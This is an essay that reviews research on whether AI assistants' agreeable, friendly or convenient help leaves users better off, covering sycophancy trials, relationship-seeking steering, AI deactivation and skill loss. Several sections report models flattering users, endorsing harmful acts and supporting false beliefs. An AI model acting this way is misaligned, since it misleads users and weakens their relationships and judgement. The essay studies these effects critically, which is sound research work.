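None of these studies tested a model's predictions of how its own reply would affect someone's wellbeing. A developer could test this by adding forecasts to the trial described earlier, in which the assistant writes the angry message straight away for a random half of people and asks the other half what the message is for before writing it. Before each volunteer was randomly assigned, the model would record the wellbeing score it expected that person to have a month later under each reply.

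The developer can't check the forecast for any one person, but it can group people by the forecast and compare those who got the question with those who got the message. Suppose 3,200 people take part, and the model expects the question to be better for half of them and worse for the other half. The results might look like this:

| Model's forecast for the question, compared with the message | Average score with the question | Average score with the message | Real difference |
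|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points better | 63 | 59 | +4 |
| 4 points worse | 58 | 60 | −2 |

The forecasts in this invented result are useful but twice as large as the real differences. Between the two rows, the forecast changes by 12 points and the real difference by 6, a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model predicted the sizes correctly, and a ratio near 0 that its forecasts did not distinguish the two groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each real difference has a margin of error of about 2 points.

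The developer could also calculate how much the forecasts help. Compared with writing the message for everyone, asking everyone the question would raise the average score by 1 point, and asking only the people the model expects to benefit would raise it by 2 points.

A fair test would compare the model's forecasts with simpler ones, including a forecast of no effect, which matched the trained models in the Swedish trial, and a regression on a few questions about the friendship. Comparing the model's forecasts with the women's own and a counsellor's would show whether it foresees effects better than people do. The developer would also have to hide the forecast from the assistant during the rest of the month, because an assistant that knew the prediction could steer someone towards it. The developer should exclude anyone whom either reply might seriously harm, so the experiment couldn't show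 how well the model foresees the worst outcomes.

A good result would strengthen the view that assistants should aim at long-term wellbeing, because an assistant could then choose replies by their expected effect on the particular person. It would weaken the argument that assistants should limit their influence because nobody can predict it, but it wouldn't settle which of a person's wants the assistant should serve. If the ratio were near zero, the developer would still know from the trial which reply was better on average, but would have no good reason to let the assistant make exceptions based on its own forecasts.

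## Whether help that feels good leaves people better off later

The woman in the invented quarrel gives her highest rating to the reply that harms her most. Several recent studies have looked for this pattern in real people. How harmful a reply appears in these studies depends heavily on what the researchers compared it with.

### How readily assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often assistants affirm their users. The researchers gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Another language model then judged whether each reply endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans, who did so 39% of the time.

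The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had voted that each poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. For 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the figure was 47%. However, the rates for advice requests and harmful acts count only replies that took a clear side. A typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the harmful acts, so it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

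All these models are now outdated. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six mostly newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simulated user announced a rash plan, such as quitting a steady job to live on essays that earned $75 a month. The facts were always the same, but in some conversations the user also expressed burnout, loneliness and desperation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' encouragement averaged 18.6 without the emotion and 31.5 with it. It rose in five of the six models, most in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 25 to 48. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 10 or below.

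Most of these scores are low, so the models usually urged caution. But five of the models urged it less when the user was upset, as the woman in the quarrel is when she asks for her message.

### One affirming conversation

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. Half got an assistant that sided with them, and half got one that did not.

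Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Average after agreement minus average after disagreement | Imagined disputes (804 and 801 people) | Own conflicts (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
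| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants still preferred the agreeable replies, rating them 9–15% higher for quality. They also trusted the agreeable assistant more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with a similar question. They often called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault if the assistant had disagreed with them, compared with 50% if it had agreed.

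In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Low approval can therefore be misleading too, since it doesn't mean the advice had little effect.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. In the conversations about real conflicts, willingness to repair the relationship was roughly 5 after disagreement and 4.5 after agreement. Without a score for people who had talked to nobody, we can't tell whether the agreeable assistant lowered willingness, the disagreeing assistant raised it, or both. Whichever is true, a developer who chose between the two assistants by users' ratings would pick the one that left people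 less willing to make up.

The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know how many participants later apologised or whether apologising helped them. In the imagined disputes, an apology was probably due, since readers had already judged who was at fault. In the real disputes, the researchers had only the participant's account, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

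*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, participants who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Some of the gap in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the disagreeing assistant giving people a reason to reconsider. This is only a guess, because the studies measured different things.

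### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues' main work is a set of five further studies with 3,075 people in total. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what kinds of support they would want. They wanted understanding and encouragement much more from friends and family than from AI, but valued practical advice from both about equally.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version gave them more of the understanding (d = 0.54) and encouragement (d = 0.73) they had wanted from friends, but not detectably more information. In the third study, of 592 people, those who had just used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make someone close to them understand the problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked it through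 enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study was a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to the sycophantic version, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support could be harmful. For the neutral version, GPT-4o wrote a reply and a second step removed any affirmation.

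People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and felt better after each conversation than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

That difference is small (d = 0.20) and comes from an exploratory measure. In a random pair with one person from each group, the user of the sycophantic version would be the less satisfied one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the trial's four main outcomes, only one differed detectably between the two versions, which was how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice instead of someone close to them. The sycophantic version did not detectably make people feel less understood by others, less open to being wrong, or more superior to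 the average person, and it had no detectable effect on their emotional wellbeing.

The lower satisfaction may come from people comparing their friends with an assistant that always understood, rather than from the friends becoming worse company. People with the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. They couldn't randomly assign the size of the gap, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

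In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice. Many users could apparently tell comfort from usefulness, so asking about both would give a developer information that a thumbs-up or a simple choice leaves out. The result also counts against Anderson and colleagues' approach of relying on users to choose a more challenging assistant for themselves.

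### Advice that people follow

Someone can also like advice, act on it and end up no better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes to a version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update that made it flattering. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to talk about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. The assistant also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

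The researchers combined ten measures, including WHO-5, into one wellbeing score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of around 1. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, after adjusting for their starting scores. By the follow-up, they scored only 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. In every condition, about 6–8% of people had become noticeably more depressed or anxious.

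The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial measures what talking to an AI about a problem adds to talking to one about hobbies. It doesn't compare talking to an AI with not talking to one. Suppose people who talked to nobody would have lost 3 points of wellbeing over those weeks, and any friendly conversation with an AI prevents the loss. Both groups would stay level, and the trial would show no difference even though the AI had helped everyone. The trial would also show no difference if talking to an AI about any topic lowered everyone's wellbeing by 3 points.

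Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice rated its benefit about 1 point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. The same was true of people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps following almost any suggestion does people good, or people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

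Knowing more about a person's present state seems to have made the assistant slightly more helpful. When it had information such as their questionnaire answers, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% otherwise, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. These people still fared no better than the hobby group. The trial also used a filter to block potentially harmful replies, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen, so it provides little evidence about unfiltered advice.

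The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and some people may have done what they already intended to do. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real stakes after consulting an AI, another person or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic, but there was no detectable difference in donation decisions between the three groups.

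### Liking an assistant and wanting more of it

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year but still crave them as much as ever. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant that behaves like a friend could cause users' liking and wanting to diverge.

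They needed an assistant whose friendliness they could adjust like the dose of a drug. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues computed one more list, called a steering vector, from thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. During a conversation, they added a multiple of this vector to the numbers in one layer:

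new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector.

At λ = 1, the model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows interest in them. At 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. A user can easily talk a model out of a written instruction to be friendly, but requests to change tone had little effect on a steered model. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at λ = 0.28.

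In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK were asked to talk to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1, and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. The table compares people who got positive values with people who got negative ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
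|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was, over the month | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
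| Social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

People gradually came to like the friendly versions less and the cold ones more. The friendly versions were still rated higher after a month, but a developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate that advantage nearly threefold. Sadness at the end of the week grew in all groups and grew fastest with the friendly versions, so people wanted those versions more even as they liked them less.

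Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of friendliness (λ = 0.5), and the friendliest version put people off. Developers who follow users' ratings would therefore end up with a moderately friendly assistant, close to the level that also produced the most attachment.

After four weeks, the estimated effect of friendliness on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. That is 1 point either way on the invented wellbeing scale, which has a standard deviation of 20. Friendly versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but the effect shrank over the month.

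The choice of topic had a small effect on emotional health. People who discussed personal matters with the AI ended the month 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. The gap may exist because discussing politics helped, not because discussing personal matters did harm. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. They fared about as well as the people who discussed personal matters all month, and worse than those who discussed politics. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

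Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", a medical term that seems too strong here. The pattern describes changes in two ratings, and doesn't show that anyone's life got worse. If both ratings had drifted up or down at random, a quarter of people would have fitted it. The difference between the randomised groups is still evidence that friendliness makes the pattern somewhat more common. But turning up λ also made the model much more sycophantic, so it is less clear which aspect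 of friendliness is responsible.

### What users approve of in real conversations

People in a trial talk to an assistant because researchers pay them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what users of Anthropic's assistant Claude approve of in ordinary use. Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues used a language model to look for "disempowerment potential" in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A conversation has this potential if the user might come away with false beliefs, let the assistant decide what is right or wrong, or hand over actions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

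Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and this pattern was similar across subjects. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any, and its high rating may be deserved. Someone who asks for a complete message to send to a partner may be pleased because the message is good. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

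Some conversations contained evidence of what happened next. In one group of about 50, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me", and some reported that the message had damaged the relationship or that the other person had blocked them. These are the closest real cases to the invented angry message. In another group of about 50, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that Claude had supported. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the beliefs.

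Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had acted against their own values, but more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret to identify cases where people had acted against their values. The method doesn't explain the high ratings for false beliefs, which show a weakness of approval as a measure, because users can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed. A user who regrets a message may also never return to the conversation to say so.

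Developers don't have to train on raw thumbs-up ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model used in training, that was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they generated up to 32 replies and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The preference model was less biased towards disempowering replies than users' ratings were, but using it to choose replies did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

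Asking users again later may correct some mistakes if they have learned something in the meantime, but it won't help if they have heard only the assistant's side. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated 71 conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later. Only trust changed detectably, and it mostly fell. The result was barely significant (p = 0.045) and, with several ratings compared, could easily be chance. People who reconsidered often did so because they had come across something relevant, such as an article or a colleague's message.

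### How far approval and benefit come apart

People sometimes like help that also benefits them. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot that helped people set goals with a questionnaire and a control condition in about 320 people. Participants were more willing to recommend the chatbot than either alternative, and it also improved their progress. Part of the benefit may not last. The chatbot initially made people feel more accountable for their goals, but two weeks later they felt no more accountable than those who had used the questionnaire. Still, users who favoured the chatbot were right that it was worth having. They had a definite goal and could see whether they were getting closer to it.

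The clearest conflicts occur where users have no such check. An assistant that agrees with them can make them surer that they were right in a quarrel, or make their friends seem less understanding, and neither change feels like a loss or shows up in their mood. A hedonist, who counts only how people feel, will therefore find almost nothing in the trials to worry about, but someone who values friendship and true beliefs for their own sake will find small losses.

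No trial reproduced the invented example, in which the reply that users liked best lowered their wellbeing by 12 points. Where researchers measured wellbeing over several weeks, the versions people preferred left them about as well off as the others, on average. Approval therefore seems more uninformative than harmful as a signal of general wellbeing. A developer who chose a friendlier or more agreeable assistant because users liked it would probably not make the average user more depressed, but couldn't justifiably claim to have made anyone's life better. Critics of following approval often make a stronger objection, but this one still undermines the practical case for it, because collecting more ratings doesn't help if they are uninformative.

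Asking users whether a reply was helpful, instead of whether they liked it, would have worked as a remedy in one trial but not in another. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the friendly versions more engaging but no more helpful, whereas people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found the sycophantic version more helpful too. Users can easily notice and discount an assistant's friendliness, but its agreement is harder to discount because users who already think they are right will take it for good judgement.

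These averages may not hold for heavier use. The longest trial lasted four weeks, with conversations of 5–10 minutes a day. Researchers set the schedule and offered the topics, so most participants hadn't sought out an assistant to take their side. Someone who talks to one for hours every night because nobody else agrees with them might be affected much more, but an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve a trial that randomly assigned people to do this.

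## Whether useful help displaces other people and a person's own effort

Even an accurate answer without flattery can leave someone worse off if it replaces something that was good for them. Suppose a new employee can't get a spreadsheet to balance. She used to ask the man at the next desk, but now she asks an assistant, which answers correctly in seconds. She rates the answer highly, and he gets on with his own work. But asking him also used to lead to coffee, office gossip and, in time, a friend she could ring when her car broke down. Displacement is the loss of human contact or personal effort that results when people use an AI for things they used to ask others for or do themselves.

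Rating a single answer could not reveal this loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has 60 such questions a year, and each one she takes to the assistant saves her time worth 0.05 points of wellbeing. She and her colleague become friends if she asks him at least 20 questions in the year, and the friendship is worth 5 points to her. If she takes one question to the assistant and the other 59 to him, they still become friends. If she takes all 60 to the assistant, she saves time worth 3 points but misses out on the friendship, so she ends the year 2 points worse off than if she had always asked him.

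Randomising single replies, which worked for the angry message, would miss this too, because whether the assistant or the colleague answers one question makes almost no difference to the friendship. To detect displacement, researchers have to change how someone uses AI for weeks and see how other parts of their life change.

### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took assistants away from people who already used them. Earlier experiments had mostly given AI to new users. Dora Zhao, the lead author, said her team wanted to study sustained use because assistants had become so common (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

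The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of their earlier conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tested cases like the spreadsheet much more than companionship.

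| Outcome | Fourteen-day group compared with one-day group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (could be chance) |
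| Emotional state and general wellbeing | No detectable difference |

The effect on loneliness is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who took the longer break would be less lonely about 53% of the time. The estimate is also uncertain, since the reported p-value implies a plausible range from about −0.19 to −0.01. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 or more. When a trial cannot reliably detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, so the true effect may be even smaller.

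Some participants described displacement directly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of those on the longer break mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. More (18.8%) described seeking out company in general, 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and about 42% noticed little or no change. Giving up any absorbing technology might have some of these benefits, and Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which people who left social media also spent more time with others.

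Participants' expectations could also have influenced the results. People notice when they have lost their assistant, so the study could not hide the treatment as a drug trial can with a dummy pill. Someone who has agreed to do without AI for two weeks may guess that the researchers expect them to see more of their friends, and then do so or report doing so. The one-day break was partly meant to make the purpose harder to guess, but it did little to hide it, because that group could use AI again on the second day. Zhao and colleagues report no measure of what participants expected. It is reassuring that the longer break did not improve reported mood or general wellbeing, since it might have if people were simply saying that it had done them good. But a participant could have expected only a busier social life. Asking people at the start what they expected would have helped to settle this.

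More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%), perhaps because the bonus for keeping to the break was only $5.71, compared with $80. Correcting for the difference in dropout gave similar estimates. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who depend on it most.

It is hard to tell how long the benefit would last. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, and the fourteen-day group was still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. But by then its members also reported using AI less than the other group, so part of the lasting benefit may have come from their continuing to use it less. Usage records from those who shared them showed no detectable difference in use between the groups. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer before the study benefited more from the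 break, but the number of minutes they used it each day made no difference.

A permanent break from AI might have different effects. Asking colleagues for help may be a pleasant change for two weeks, but after six months the colleagues could tire of the questions. The participants' friends and colleagues also had their own assistants during the trial. If everyone gave up AI, more people would be looking for someone to ask, and more would be used to answering. A trial that changes the habits of a few hundred scattered individuals can't measure that effect.

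### Do lonelier people simply use AI more?

Other researchers have followed AI users without taking anything away from them. Their results are harder to interpret, because loneliness can also be a reason to use AI. Suppose an assistant has no effect on loneliness, but lonelier people use it more. Half its users score 60 out of 100 on a loneliness questionnaire and talk to it for 20 minutes a day, while the other half score 40 and talk to it for 10 minutes. The heavier users score 20 points higher, although the assistant caused none of the difference.

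*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial for MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. By the end, participants on average were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so either change could have had another cause, such as holidays or the season.

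People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. This finding attracts the most attention, but participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have been the cause. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes only part of this problem. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The two organisations' joint statement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), acknowledges that the results don't show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

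Adjusting for time spent can bias even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups. After this adjustment, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text. But the voices made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text), so comparing only people who talked for equally long means comparing different kinds of people, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

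*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, invented partners and the like, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Each standard deviation of more intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with 0.14 standard deviations lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an estimated loss by this route of about 0.02 standard deviations, or about half a point on the invented wellbeing scale.

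This study can't show cause either. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use, so people may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. Only 37% of the original participants returned. Most of the others had left the recruitment website, but people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were also less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but unmeasured ones may remain. A survey of users also can't measure the effect on friends and relatives, who, as Zhang and colleagues point out, lose company too when someone spends their evenings with a chatbot.

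Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), looked at an earlier step, whether people still feel comfortable asking each other for advice. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI knew nothing about the user, a second remembered earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in. Participants who used either of the first two versions became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those who used the third did not.

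The trial had no group that went without AI, so the researchers can't be sure that the conversations caused the fall. Answering the same questions twice in a week might also change the answers. But people were randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant, so the trial can show how the versions' effects differed. Users of the questionnaire version ended the week more comfortable asking experts for advice than users of the version without personal information (d = 0.29). The difference for friends was similar but less certain. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, which makes it a less natural substitute for a friend. If so, developers could reduce displacement through design. However, the researchers measured comfort, not whether anyone stopped asking for advice.

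The most recent study, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), found no clear link between Claude users' wellbeing and how much they used Claude. Their approach to AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use. The survey measured life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and how capable people felt.

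Intentionality, Anthropic's term for using AI deliberately and feeling in control of it, was the approach that mattered. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), reports that intentionality was most closely related to self-knowledge, with a correlation of 0.36, so it accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge (0.36²). Nobody was assigned to use AI deliberately, and people whose lives are going well may find it easier to do so. The two measures also overlap, because someone who says they understand their own decisions is likely to say that they decide when to use AI.

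The weak link with the amount of use doesn't rule out displacement. If lonely people use AI more but it makes them a little less lonely, the two patterns could cancel out. An hour spent asking AI questions that would have gone to a colleague could also do more harm than three hours using it for work nobody else would have helped with. Anthropic's participants reported no clear change in their relationships over six months, although 虎嗅网 reports that 7% described turning to AI instead of asking for help.

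Almost all the evidence that ordinary use of an assistant displaces human contact comes from the trial by Zhao and colleagues. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who used the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one.

### What people can still do on their own

An assistant can also displace a person's own effort. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had taken the longer break felt more competent two weeks after it ended (0.18 standard deviations), though not at the end of the break. This doesn't show that they had become more competent, but several experiments have tested ability directly.

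The usual method is to let a randomly chosen half of participants use AI for a task, then test everyone without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked without AI. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or able.

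*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in a Turkish high school. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% higher marks on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower marks on the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. Another group had a version designed to give hints instead of answers. Compared with students without AI, this group got 127% higher marks on the practice problems and about the same marks on the exam.

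Help may also make people quicker to give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it. When the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, those people did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People are unlikely to lose a skill that quickly, but they may have got used to an easier way of working and found it unpleasant to go back.

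But using AI can also help people learn to do a task themselves. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI writing tool, then write one unaided. Those who had practised with AI improved more (d = 0.40), despite putting in less effort, and were still ahead a day later. Forecasters had predicted that practising with AI would make people learn less. Just seeing an AI-written example helped about as much as practising with the tool, so people seem to have learned by studying a good letter.

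The results are consistent with each other if the effect of help on skill depends on which part of the work the assistant takes over. A beginner can read a good cover letter and copy its structure, but reading a finished solution to an equation gives little practice in solving one. This explanation came after the results, though, and the forecasters' mistake is a reason not to trust it too much. The tests also came soon after the help ended, so they don't show how years of using an assistant affect a skill.

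Anthropic's survey covers a longer period but relies on self-reports. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the average score for how capable people felt fell from 4.21 to 4.12 over six months, the only detectable change among four wellbeing measures. The fall was not related to how much people used Claude, and those who increased their use felt slightly more capable. In interviews, 25% of 18–24-year-olds said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. The skills they mentioned most included writing code line by line and thinking independently.

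Younger people may be at greater risk because they are still learning what older people already know. They may also feel less capable for reasons unrelated to their own use of AI, such as a difficult job market. The survey had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI. But 虎嗅网 reports that 80% of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, although 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI.

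### When displacement does no harm

Much of what assistants displace may be no loss. A new employee who asks an assistant instead of the man at the next desk may dislike him, and he may be glad to have fewer interruptions. She could also use the time she saves to see people she prefers. But in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants socialised at least as much without AI and did not work detectably longer. If AI had freed many hours for friends, they should have had less time for them without it, so this is evidence against a large benefit from freed time, at least over two weeks. Participants may have got less done in the same hours without AI, which would matter to their employers and perhaps later to them.

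The case for an assistant's help is much stronger for people who have nobody to ask, because it can't displace a conversation that was never going to happen. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a collection of interviews with Claude users, an American freelancer says that Claude's reading of their medical history led to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study that gave voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, but everyone got a device, so the study can't show that the assistant was responsible. The fall was larger among those whose device could make video calls, and one man used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time.

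However, talking to an AI may not have the same benefits as talking to a person. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial in which nearly 300 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a very supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. So an assistant may do more good by helping someone meet people than by keeping them company, even if they have no friends nearby.

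Some skills are also not worth keeping. Few people regret being slow at long division, and someone who wants a working program may not want to become a programmer. An Israeli lawyer whom Anthropic interviewed saves time by having AI review contracts, but fears losing the ability to read them alone. That loss would matter little in practice if the assistant were always available and reliable, but if it sometimes misses a clause, the lawyer needs the skill to notice. The lawyer may also value being able to read and think unaided for its own sake, as an objective list theorist would.

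An assistant therefore can't tell from a request whether helping will displace anything that matters. The same question about a spreadsheet may come from someone who needs to learn the method, someone who will never need it again, or someone who would otherwise have made a friend by asking another person. Limits on influencing what users want don't address this, because explaining a formula doesn't change anyone's desires. Asking users about their aims would help the assistant avoid displacing learning, since people usually know whether they are trying to learn, but it would help less with friendships that haven't formed yet.

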